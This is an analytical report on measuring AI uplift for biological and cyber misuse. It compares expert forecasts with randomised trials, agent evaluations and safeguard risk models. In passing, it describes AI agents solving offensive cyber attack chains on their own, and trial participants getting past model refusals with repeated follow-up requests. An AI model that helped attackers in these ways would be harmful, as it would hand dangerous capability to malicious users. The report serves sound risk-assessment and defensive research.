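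The panel's newest forecasts may repeat the older mistake. After learning the result, Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. Half of the 2026 forecasts were between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, five successes is the only result in that range. If the true rate were 7%, chance alone would produce anything from about two to ten successes.

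The forecasters' close agreement that there will be little progress looks doubtful, because newer models no longer make several of the cloning mistakes that held participants back in 2025. Parry and colleagues also wonder whether the results of a repeat trial would exceed these forecasts, as the test scores did.

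## Estimating uplift for cyber attacks, where human trials are scarce

Most estimates of cyber uplift come from expert panels, whose members are told how well an AI does on a benchmark and judge how much it would help an attacker. Few trials exist to check their judgements. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised trial with 157 people for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and found little clear uplift from the chatbots of 2025. RAND published these findings in May 2026, but they were already out of date. By April, AI agents, which run commands and react to the results on their own, could solve the trial's challenges with almost no human help.

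### From a benchmark score to a success rate

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried the panel approach on a single step of an attack. They used Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles ranked by how long the fastest human team took on each. They told cybersecurity experts the hardest puzzle an AI could solve, then asked them to estimate the chance that a criminal group with that AI would succeed in creating malware to use against a large company. The experts were given a starting figure of 25% for success without AI, which professional forecasters had supplied for another study.

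The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the AI models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. They assumed the group had already got past the AI's safeguards, so both estimates are for a pre-mitigation model.

The second range is wide because the experts worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. For the fourth of the five puzzles they considered, the first group's final estimates averaged 58% and the second group's 33%. These are gains of 33 and 8 percentage points over the starting figure, so a perfect safeguard would be worth about four times as much on the first group's figures. The first group reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill and would benefit greatly from an AI that has it. The second group thought that puzzles are isolated problems, whereas a real attack involves many connected ones. Both groups knew exactly what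 the AI could do on the benchmark, so more benchmark scores would not have resolved their disagreement.

By that point the estimates came from only five experts, three in one group and two in the other, because two had left after an hour and Murray and colleagues had excluded two more who misread the question. The experts had 15 minutes per puzzle and saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some said this order had raised their estimates slightly.

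### Nine attacks, split into steps

In December 2025, SaferAI, the organisation behind this pilot, published two papers that extend the approach to whole attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out the procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine scenarios, from an amateur's email fraud to espionage by a state. In each scenario, yearly damage is the number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

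The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Experts estimate each chance assuming the attacker has completed the previous step. This avoids the underestimate that came from multiplying separate task rates in Active Site's trial, but only if the experts base each estimate on the attackers who would get that far.

The human panel followed the IDEA protocol, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Nine of the 43 experts approached took part. For each quantity, every expert worked alone to give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. Superforecasters then led an online discussion to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts revised their answers alone. The experts do not have to agree, because the researchers combine the final answers mathematically.

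Each expert had to give 50 estimates per scenario, for ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. The human panel therefore covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For all nine, the researchers used a simulated panel in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented experts. One human expert checked the simulated answers for implausible values.

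A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, combines the estimates. The user sets the benchmark score, which determines the range of values for each step and quantity. A computer then draws random values from these ranges many times and multiplies the values in each draw. Each draw uses only one expert's answers, so that one person's high estimates stay together.

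The table below multiplies the simulated panel's most likely values for the ransomware scenario. The totals are rough because they ignore the uncertainty around each value.

| | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
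| Damage per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Yearly damage | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

On these figures, the AI of October 2025 multiplies the yearly damage by about 2.5. The higher success rate accounts for a factor of 1.7, and the rest comes from more groups, more attempts and greater damage per success. A trial that measures success rates could test only the factor of 1.7.

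Comparing the published figures directly would give a very different answer, that AI cuts attackers' chance of success by three quarters, from 6.4% to 1.6%. But the 6.4% is a product of best estimates, while the 1.6% that Murray and colleagues report for attacks with AI is the most likely value from the simulation. The simulated results have a long tail of high values, and the most likely value of such a distribution can be far below its average.

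### Where the human and simulated panels differed

The simulated panel's estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were often lower than the experts', by as much as 70%. The human panel therefore expected much larger increases in total damage, sometimes more than ten times as large.

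The first result is not enough reason to trust the simulated panel, even for an analyst who needs only a success rate, because small gaps between the panels compound over many steps. If the simulated panel's answers were 6% lower at each of the six steps the experts estimated, the overall chance of success would be 31% lower. Agreement between the panels also does not show that either is right, because both started from the same baseline and benchmark tasks.

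The human experts disagreed most about the quantities for which the simulated panel gave lower estimates, and they disagreed more as the assumed AI became more capable. Some thought that automation would let criminals launch many more attacks. Others doubted that criminals would want to, since more attacks attract more police attention. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, and Murray and colleagues suspect that this expert overlooked the baseline.

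The simulated experts agreed with each other more closely than the humans did, perhaps because one model does not reason very differently across five roles. Their main advantage is lower cost. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that language models may have learned enough from threat reports and technical literature to give useful estimates, and could repeat the exercise whenever threats change. That would help because a human panel takes weeks or months to answer.

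With the AI of October 2025, the estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI might mislead or hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall comes from how they expressed uncertainty. For example, the baseline for a quantity might have a most likely value of 10, a maximum of 60 and an average of about 20. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 12 but lowers the maximum to 15, the average still falls.

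The benchmarks are also poor proxies for some of the quantities being estimated. For example, the researchers had no test of negotiating skill, so they used a benchmark chosen partly for its cryptography puzzles to estimate the chance that a victim pays. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers and suggest using the estimates to compare and rank risks. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one of the modellers adds that the models treat their parameters as independent, although attackers would probably attempt an attack more often if they found it profitable.

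### The trial with 157 people

Aguirre and colleagues ran their trial between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI. Both groups attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of linked challenges. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains are little help in estimating uplift, as with the core tasks in Active Site's trial.

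On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Most of the trial's estimates of uplift in completion were not statistically significant. If novices made up half the sample and 20% of them succeeded without AI, the 95% interval around their 18-point gain would run from about −2 to +38 points. The 13-point difference between the two groups' gains would be even less certain. An analyst would also need the novices' actual completion rate without AI to convert their gain into a risk ratio.

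Novices benefited most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as AI helping them get started, by improving their basic skills, their motivation or both. If they are right, AI may increase the number of people who attempt attacks more than it improves how well they carry them out, and a safeguard model that holds the number of attempts fixed would miss that effect.

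Among those who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. These differences were not significant either. They may also understate the benefit, because the AI group's finishers could include slower people who would not have finished without AI.

The models' safeguards were active during the trial. Half of the people with AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. The results are therefore estimates of uplift from safeguarded models, and uplift from the pre-mitigation models could be higher.

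### Other studies of people and AI

The remaining human evidence is weaker because it lacks random assignment. The largest comparison comes from NeuroGrid, a three-day contest on the training platform Hack The Box. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, about 73% of 120 teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. With samples this large, the 27-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the teams chose their own category, and teams that can set up AI agents may already be better at security.

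Reports of the contest also differ on who benefited. Help Net Security describes the largest advantage among lower-ranked teams, while IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. A team's rank is a poor measure of its skill, because using AI changes the rank. A trial would need to test skill beforehand and assign the AI at random.

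*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 participants who used AI in a university contest and ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. That comparison shows how much a person adds to an AI, rather than the uplift a person gets from using one. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) studied one newcomer, herself one of the two authors, who used an AI agent framework on challenges from an Austrian competition. They compared her performance with survey answers from 29 people who had tried the same competition. They conclude that the AI made it easier to get started, but a success rate can't be estimated from one person's experience.

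An analyst who wants a measured estimate of cyber uplift thus has only one moderate-sized randomised trial to use. It tested safeguarded models from 2025 and produced usable results for only the easiest of its three attacks.

### When the agent does the work

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20. The researchers' instructions contained no real security knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process got stuck. People with chatbots in the trial had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges.

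Not all of these successes were independent, since one model used another's progress on the same target. Even so, an analyst who had used the trial to estimate near-zero uplift on the harder challenges would have been badly wrong within months.

If an agent does all the technical work, everyone who uses it succeeds at about the agent's own rate, and uplift is still that rate minus the person's success rate without AI. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time gives 58 percentage points of uplift to a novice who would succeed 2% of the time alone, and 10 points to an expert who would succeed 50% of the time. Researchers can measure the agent's rate by running it, so they need human participants mainly to measure how often people succeed without AI.

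A chatbot trial measures how well people ask questions and follow the answers, as well as what the model can do. In Zhang and colleagues' biology study, novices often scored below the models they were using. In cyber, an agent can avoid this loss by carrying out the steps itself.

Agents also weaken the link between uplift and harm, because attackers can run many at once. Suppose a group makes 200 attempts a year by hand and 6.4% succeed, giving about 13 successful attacks. With agents, it makes 2,000 attempts a year and 5% succeed, giving 100. A trial would show negative uplift because the success rate fell, even though the number of successful attacks rose almost eightfold. For this kind of misuse, the number of attempts may matter more than the success rate.

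### Checking an elicited number

Agent evaluations provide one check. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 attempted two attacks on simulated networks, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial one. Newer models did better. Raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved results by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. Raising the budget takes money but no skill, so an evaluation on a small budget can underestimate what a well-funded novice could achieve.

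An evaluation of this kind can test a panel's estimate for a single step. Suppose the experts say that attackers with AI succeed at a step 66% of the time, but an agent succeeds in 95% of runs on a simulated network without defenders. The two figures are consistent only if defenders would stop about 30% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. Researchers can test that assumption by adding defenders to the simulation. Sperisen and colleagues recommend such tests, although they cost more and their results depend on how skilled the defenders are.

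Evaluations go out of date too. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports an AISI finding that the length of cyber tasks newer models could complete had doubled in 4.7 months. If that pace continued, models in December 2026 could complete tasks about ten times as long as models in August 2025 could. The panels' estimates for the "best AI of October 2025" are therefore of little use for a current model. The estimates for an AI that solves every benchmark task may be closer, but they would be the same for every model that does so.

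Documented misuse shows what real attackers choose to do, which tests with agents or volunteers cannot show. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a risk assessment must consider whether attackers adopt a capability and how much damage it could do, as well as whether the model has it. In June 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts involved in misuse, which casts doubt on the assumption that attackers are more dangerous if they are technically sophisticated or use a wider range of techniques. This is a reason to be cautious about models that assign risk by skill level.

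Such records can correct an estimate of who uses AI and for which steps, but they cannot provide an estimate of uplift. They include only the misuse that a company detected on its own service, and nobody knows how well the same attackers would have done without AI.

A broader check is to compare a model's estimates with total reported losses. Murray and colleagues scaled their baseline up to all ransomware criminals and got about $600 million a year in ransom payments, compared with a reported $813 million in 2024. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes the same test for uplift, under which modellers should revise a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage if no rise appears. Smaller errors would be hard to detect. In the industry surveys the researchers cite, average ransom payments rose 2.6-fold in one year and fell by half in another, so a 2.5-fold effect of AI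 could easily go unnoticed among ordinary changes.

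## Finding the cause of a disagreement

An expert estimate and a trial result can differ without either being wrong, because they may describe different quantities. To check, an analyst can write out each number as a full sentence that states what share of which people complete which task, in how much time, with which AI and how much practice with it, and compared with what alternative. Any difference between the two sentences is a possible cause of the disagreement.

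The epidemic risk estimated in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey and the success rates measured in Active Site's trial differ in almost every respect, so the trial does not refute the survey. Parry and colleagues' panel, however, predicted how often the trial's participants would succeed, so its forecast for the AI group was simply too high, at five times the actual rate.

When the sentences differ, the analyst needs to work out whether each difference raises or lowers the estimate. Many differences raise or lower success in both groups, with no obvious effect on the gap between them. A trial can therefore estimate attackers' success rates poorly but uplift reasonably well, or the reverse.

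### What people who run trials worry about

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 researchers for interviews in July and August 2025. Of the 16 who took part, only one worked at an AI company. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised and seven concerned with misuse. Two of the paper's ten authors also worked on Active Site's trial, so the paper is not fully independent of that trial.

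The paper sorts nine problems by the kind of validity they threaten. Construct validity is whether a study measures what it is meant to. Internal validity is whether the AI caused the gap between the groups, and external validity is whether the result holds for other people, places and times. Five of the nine problems threaten external validity, which an analyst relies on when applying a result from volunteers to attackers. Paskov and colleagues think only one of the problems has little precedent in other fields, which is that the AI can change while the study is running.

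### The people

Active Site paid its volunteers by the hour and, as Hong and colleagues report, barred them from studying the tasks outside the laboratory sessions. A determined attacker would also study in their own time. Stronger motivation would probably raise success in both groups, but it could raise or lower uplift, because persistent people may get more out of the AI or may manage without it.

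One check is whether the AI helped some kinds of participants more than others. In the cell culture task, Hong and colleagues found no clear evidence that biology experience, reasoning ability or earlier use of AI changed the AI's effect. But all the participants were close to beginners in the laboratory, so this finding can't be extended to trained attackers.

Participants also know whether they have the AI. Those who do may try harder because they expect it to work, and those who don't may get discouraged, which would exaggerate the measured uplift. Researchers can hide who had the AI from the people who assess the results, as Active Site did, but that doesn't change how hard the participants try.

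### The task and the time allowed

Active Site's trial left out acquiring materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into one project, and Hong and colleagues simplified some of the remaining work, especially the cloning. The trial's harmless virus is also easier to make than influenza, according to Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* These differences make the trial's success rates too high for a real project. An expert who had the whole project in mind should have given a lower figure than the trial found, so the differences cannot explain a forecast that was too high.

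The effect of a trial's omitted tasks on uplift depends on whether AI helps with them. Suppose AI raises success from 5% to 10% in a trial, and a fifth of the people who succeed would also complete the omitted tasks without AI. If AI doesn't help with those tasks, 1% complete the whole project without AI and 2% with it. The risk ratio is still 2, but the gain falls from 5 percentage points to 1. If AI also doubles success on the omitted tasks, 4% complete the project with AI, and the ratio rises to 4.

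An interviewee working on a cyber study told Paskov and colleagues that if the simulated environment is unrealistic, "who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another interviewee suggested asking specialists before a trial how well its tasks represent the real ones and what each possible result would imply. Their answers would then be on record before anyone had a result to defend.

Active Site's participants had 156 hours in the laboratory. More time would raise success in both groups, but it might shrink or increase the uplift. If AI mainly saves time, the internet-only group will eventually catch up, but if AI gets people past obstacles they would never overcome without it, the gap will widen.

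Results recorded during a trial can help distinguish these cases. In Zhang and colleagues' study of test questions, novices with AI kept improving on most of the tests while those without it barely improved, so a shorter time limit would have hidden some of the uplift. The AI group's six-day lead in Active Site's cell culture task might matter less to an attacker who has a year.

### Skill at using the AI

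METR warns that many trial participants may be slow to learn to use an AI well. The interviewee from an AI company thought that a person who had never used AI tools would show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning about them. Outside developers may also need months to build software that makes a new model more useful. A short trial with inexperienced users can therefore underestimate how much experienced attackers would gain.

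The clearest sign that people aren't getting the full benefit of an AI is that it scores higher alone than they do when using it, as in Zhang and colleagues' study. Participants in that study had trouble telling good answers from bad ones. Those with AI were right only about 45% of the time when they were completely confident, and those who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. Usage records can also help, although heavier users in Active Site's trial did not clearly do better.

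Researchers can measure participants' skill with AI at recruitment, balance the groups on it, or train everyone. Active Site gave participants four hours of training, which still leaves them far less practised than someone who uses AI every day. One interviewee wanted studies to separate how well people use AI now from how well they will use it a few years after a model's release. An expert asked about risk over a model's lifetime should be estimating how well people will use it later, and may reasonably give a higher number than a trial, which measures how well they use it now.

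### The model and the comparison group

A forecast for 2028 can't be tested against a trial of 2025 models. The model can also change during a trial. The interviewee working on the cyber study described a model that began refusing more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. Measured uplift falls if the model refuses more requests and rises if the model improves. METR counts four frontier models released during Active Site's trial.

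Developers can prevent part of this problem by keeping a fixed version available for the whole study. Otherwise, researchers can record which version each participant used and compare early results with late ones.

The comparison group matters just as much. Active Site blocked AI tools, and it also blocked email, messaging and posting on forums to prevent outside help. A real attacker without AI could ask other people for advice. If AI partly replaces that advice, the trial overstates uplift.

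Secret use of AI in the internet-only group has the opposite effect. If a third of that group got the full benefit of AI, a true gain of 15 percentage points would appear as 10. In Active Site's trial, 4 of 76 people admitted occasional use, which could have hidden at most about 5% of the true difference. People may not admit everything, so Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest letting participants report rule-breaking without penalty after the study. The interviewees also suggest giving participants restricted laptops and keeping the two groups apart.

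Ordinary web searches now return AI answers, so a trial that blocks those answers measures uplift over an older kind of internet. An expert who uses today's internet as the baseline should predict less uplift than such a trial finds, and both estimates can be correct.

Updating the baseline as tools improve creates what one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose each year's model raises the success rate by half over the previous year's tools, from 2% to 3%, then 4.5%, then 6.75%. The ratio in every trial would be 1.5, even though the success rate had more than tripled over the three years. Reporting the success rates themselves, along with a comparison to a fixed year, would show the rise.

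### The outcome scale

In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices gave about 3.4 times as many correct test answers with AI models as without them. Models from the same few months made no clear difference to whether participants completed Active Site's core laboratory tasks. An expert who predicted "threefold uplift" would have been nearly right about the test answers but probably wrong about the laboratory tasks.

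Where possible, the analyst should convert both numbers to success rates on the same task. If one is an average score and nobody knows what score an attack would require, the conversion isn't possible and the two numbers cannot contradict each other.

### Mistakes on the experts' side

If both numbers estimate the same thing and chance can't explain the gap, the next step is to check the experts' reasoning. A common mistake is to treat benchmark scores as a measure of practical help. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the test questions in technical terms. A novice may not know what to ask, how to recognise a wrong answer or how to follow up well. OpenAI adds that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, while existing tests rely on images selected for scientific papers.

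*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics laboratories. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Their answers after one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but a novice would not know which hint to give. The scores may be somewhat too low, because the criteria come from what each laboratory did, and another choice might also have worked.

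This mistake makes forecasts of success with AI too high. One sign is a forecast much further off for the AI group than for the internet-only group, like the panel's forecast for Active Site's trial. Asking forecasters for their reasons would show whether they relied on test scores.

Experts can also misjudge how often novices succeed unaided, as the virologists on the panel did. Applying their ratio of 1.33 to the measured unaided rate of 6.6% lowers their predicted gain from 10 percentage points to about 2, which the trial can't rule out. If using the measured rate removes most of the disagreement, it came mainly from the experts' estimate of the unaided rate, not from their view of AI.

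Such errors persist because experts rarely learn how their estimates turned out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Even on these near-term questions, forecasters waited about three years for the full score. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, so the superforecasters' lead on the laboratory trial may not carry over to other questions.

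A lack of feedback lets wide disagreements last, but it doesn't push estimates in a particular direction. After Parry and colleagues showed their panelists the trial results and the other panelists' forecasts, the forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together. Some of that may have happened because panelists copied one another. A better test is to ask experts to predict the results of several finished trials they have not seen, and score the answers before using their other estimates.

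### The objection that novices are the wrong people to test

Some critics argue that even a perfect trial with novices would measure the wrong thing. Trained people know what to ask and can spot bad answers, so they should benefit from a new model first. By the time novices succeed in a trial, people with partial training may have had dangerous help for months or years. Past attackers were often trained. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

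The evidence that trained people gain more from AI than novices do is mixed. Biologists gained more than students in OpenAI's planning trial, but they also had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber trial, novices gained more than technical participants on the easiest attack. Trained people have less room to improve, and AI may only save them time.

Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of AI with trained biologists. METR wants researchers to start piloting such studies now, but expects them to be much harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define for new research than for established procedures. Experts also differ greatly in skill, so researchers could have each one do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. Comparing each person's two results removes most of the variation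 in skill, although what they learn on the first task may help with the second.

Defenders of novice trials reply that novices vastly outnumber experts, so even a small gain among novices could add many capable attackers. In Righetti's model of lone attackers, which side is right depends on how much AI helps each group. Without AI, biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the yearly risk of 0.16%. An AI that doubled their success in the laboratory and helped nobody else would raise the risk to about 0.28%, and a novice trial would not detect the increase. To add as much risk through science and engineering graduates alone, AI would have to raise their success rate from 1% to nearly 5%.

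In Righetti's main scenario, where AI raises the graduates' rate to 11% and more people try, the PhDs account for only about an eighth of the added risk. So the critics are right about models that help trained people but not yet novices, while the defenders are right about more capable models.

That conclusion depends on Righetti's judgement that a biology PhD is ten times as likely as a graduate to attempt an attack. If the two were equally likely to try, doubling the PhDs' success would add only about 0.01 percentage points. The disagreement is therefore partly about who wants to attack, which an uplift trial cannot measure. But finding no uplift among novices in a trial does not justify assuming there is none among trained people.

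### What a mid-2025 result is worth in late 2026

Active Site's trial ended in August 2025. Since then, OpenAI has gone from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic from Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 5.5. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year. At that rate, at least two more should have followed by now.

The internet-only success rate of 6.6% is still a good starting point for similar people doing the same tasks, because what novices can do with the web when AI is blocked has probably changed little.

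The result for the AI group is becoming outdated much faster. Some people took it to confirm that text cannot teach hands-on skill, while others thought the models were not good enough yet. Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis supports the second explanation for part of the failure, because many participants followed bad advice that 2026 models no longer give. The trial's upper limit of 6.9 points for the gain therefore applies only to the models it tested. A finding of large uplift would have stayed relevant for longer, since newer models are unlikely to help less unless their safeguards are stronger.

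But better advice doesn't guarantee a large gain. More than half of the people who used a workable approach to the cloning task still failed in the lab, and the *LabBench* results show that current agents struggle to choose the next experiment. A late-2026 estimate should be higher than the 2025 result and much less certain.

Researchers could measure how quickly a result goes out of date as models improve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them up to eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That figure is weak evidence about laboratory work, but the method would work there too, and it does not require anyone to work without AI.

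Suppose people succeeded 1.3 times as often with an older model as with the internet alone, and twice as often with a newer model as with the older one. The newer model's risk ratio against the internet alone would then be 2.6, if both comparisons used similar people and the same task. The older model must still be available, which is another reason for developers to preserve fixed versions. According to METR, adding a model to a laboratory trial is relatively cheap because most of the costs are fixed.

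The age of a trial matters more when a decision cannot be reversed. METR argues that a company can release a model it hosts itself and tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift, as long as the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so an old finding of little uplift is a much weaker basis for publishing them.

### Symptoms and checks

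| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The trial found no significant effect, but the forecast is inside its interval | Too few successes | Compare the forecast with the intervals for both the ratio and the difference |
| One number is a yearly risk or an average score, the other a success rate | Different outcome scales | Convert both to success rates on one task, or do not compare them |
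| Success in both groups is far above what experts expect of real attackers | The trial left out acquisition or other stages | Estimate success at the missing stages with and without AI |
| The gap between the groups is still changing when the trial ends | The time limit | Plot successes in each group over time |
| The AI scores higher alone than people using it | Little skill at using AI | Compare practised and unpractised users |
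| Results shift partway through the trial | The model or its refusals changed | Match results to model versions |
| The internet-only group does unusually well | Hidden AI use or AI answers in search results | Check browsing records and offer an amnesty |
| The forecast is much further off for the AI group than for the internet-only group | Experts read benchmark scores as practical help | Ask forecasters for their reasons |
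| The forecast is too high for both groups, but its ratio is plausible | Experts misjudged unaided success | Apply the forecast ratio to the measured internet-only rate |
| Experts with the same information disagree widely | No feedback on past estimates | Score them on trials whose results they have not seen |
| Novices show no uplift, but trained users report large gains | The trial tested the wrong group for this threat | Test trained people with and without AI |
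| Newer models no longer make the mistakes seen in the trial | The result is out of date | Randomly assign people to the old or new model on the same task |

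## Choosing the source for each number

Every parameter in a safeguard model needs an anchor, the source of its starting value. Some analysts would anchor every parameter on trials, some on expert estimates, and some on the highest value the evidence allows. Choosing an anchor separately for each parameter fits the evidence best, provided the analyst decides in advance when a trial is too weak or too old to use.

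### Anchoring on trials

Random assignment lets a trial measure AI's effect without relying on an expert's intuition. Righetti, who helped run Active Site's trial, writes in an essay for METR that trial results may be "first among equals" as evidence about risk. Righetti also argues that because the trial measured how often novices succeed without AI, people will better understand what an uplift of 15 percentage points in a later trial would mean for policy.

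Trials can also help rule out serious risk, which developers used to do partly by showing that their models scored below experts on biology tests. Models now beat experts on most of those tests, so a high score no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a harmless one.

Righetti nevertheless rejects trials as the only basis for a risk assessment. Active Site's trial directly addressed one threat, a novice using AI to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't, and nobody knows yet whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world. A more basic problem is that no trial measures how many people will attempt an attack or how much damage a successful one would do, so an analyst who used only trial evidence could not calculate the risk.

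### Anchoring on experts

Experts can estimate things that nobody can test, such as who wants to carry out an attack, how far an epidemic would spread and what next year's models will do. Data on terrorism are so sparse that one paper Righetti cites calls expert judgement "the main source for reducing epistemic uncertainty", meaning uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge.

Expert estimates can be grounded in evidence, as Righetti's were in historical cases and comparisons with other fields. Researchers who study terrorism risk recommend keeping models simple enough to inspect, discussing the threat in words as well as numbers, and consulting experts with a representative range of views. Numerical forecasts are also specific enough to be shown wrong.

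The main objection to using expert estimates is that experts expected far too many novices to succeed with AI in the one laboratory trial that tested their predictions. Defenders can answer that predicting how students will do in an eight-week trial is a different skill from judging what terrorists want. That may be true, but attacks are so rare that experts get almost no feedback, so there is little evidence that they judge terrorists' aims better than they predict trial results. This answer justifies using expert estimates where no measurement exists, but not in place of a good measurement.

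### Taking a cautious upper bound

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. For each parameter, its author needs a value that the true value is unlikely to exceed, rather than the most likely value. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of the assumptions in their example are false, but argue that the developer can make all of them conservative. For instance, the people who test the safeguards should be more competent on average than the novices they stand in for.

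The argument for caution is that an unnecessary safeguard takes engineering time and blocks some legitimate users, while a missing one could contribute to a catastrophe. Brent and McKelvey warn that safety assessments that rely on poor benchmarks and on the importance of tacit knowledge (practical skill that is hard to put into words) may create a false sense of security.

However, an analyst who doubles the number of attempts, the damage and the uplift, each to be on the safe side, gets eight times the best estimate of the added risk, because the three are multiplied together. Overestimates like this lead to what Clymer and colleagues call "crying wolf". A better method is to carry the uncertainty in each parameter through the calculation and choose a cautious value once, at the end. Righetti's simulations allow this. The estimate with AI is 1.0% a year and the top of its 90% range is 13%,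 so a reader can see how much caution the higher figure contains.

The cautious value also depends on the question. A high estimate of uplift is cautious for deciding whether a model is safe to release, but not for claiming that a safeguard has removed a certain amount of risk, because high uplift makes the safeguard look more valuable. An analyst who uses the same inflated figure for both purposes will overstate both the danger and how much of it the safeguard removed.

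### A source for each parameter

The table sets out a rule that uses trials for what they measure and experts for the rest.

| Parameter | Anchor | Evidence for adjusting it |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' success with the internet alone on tested tasks | The trial's internet-only group | Known differences between volunteers and attackers |
| Novices' uplift on tested tasks | The trial's estimate and interval | Tests of newer models |
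| Trained attackers' success and uplift | Experts | A trial with trained people, once one exists |
| The step from tested tasks to a real attack | Experts who have seen the trial result | Past attacks and failed plots |
| Attempts per year | Experts | Historical cases and records of misuse |
| Damage per success | Experts | Past outbreaks or reported losses |
| Uplift from future models | Experts, starting from the latest trial | The next trial |
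| Share of uplift that safeguards remove | Red-team tests | Records of where the safeguards were running |

For cyber attacks that an AI agent carries out by itself, tests of the agent can replace the trial's AI group.

The last row includes operating records because red-team scores and other test results don't show whether a safeguard is switched on in deployment. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that those classifiers had not run on some of its traffic for eleven months.

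The rule needs an expiry date. In January 2026, an analyst following it would have taken cyber uplift from the UK AI Security Institute's newly finished trial, which AI agents had made obsolete by April. The rule also needs an exception for trials like RAND's, which tested only safeguarded models.

Mixing sources also risks combining numbers that describe different people. Suppose a trial finds that 10% of novices can do the laboratory work with AI, and experts say that half of the people who can do that work would also manage everything outside the laboratory. Multiplying the two gives 5%. But if the experts were thinking of trained scientists, and only a tenth of the successful novices would manage the rest, the true figure is 1%. The analyst can avoid this error by describing the successful novices to the experts and asking how many of them would manage the rest.

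An analyst who chooses a source for each parameter could pick whichever numbers produce the desired answer. To guard against this, the analyst can record the choices, and the reasons for dropping a source, before seeing the results, as researchers do with a trial's primary endpoint.

### When the trial is weak or old

Four conditions cover most of the problems with existing trials:

- If both ends of the trial's interval would lead to the same decision, use its central estimate.
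- If they would lead to different decisions, treat the interval as the plausible range for the tested models, and ask experts who have seen the result for an estimate within it.
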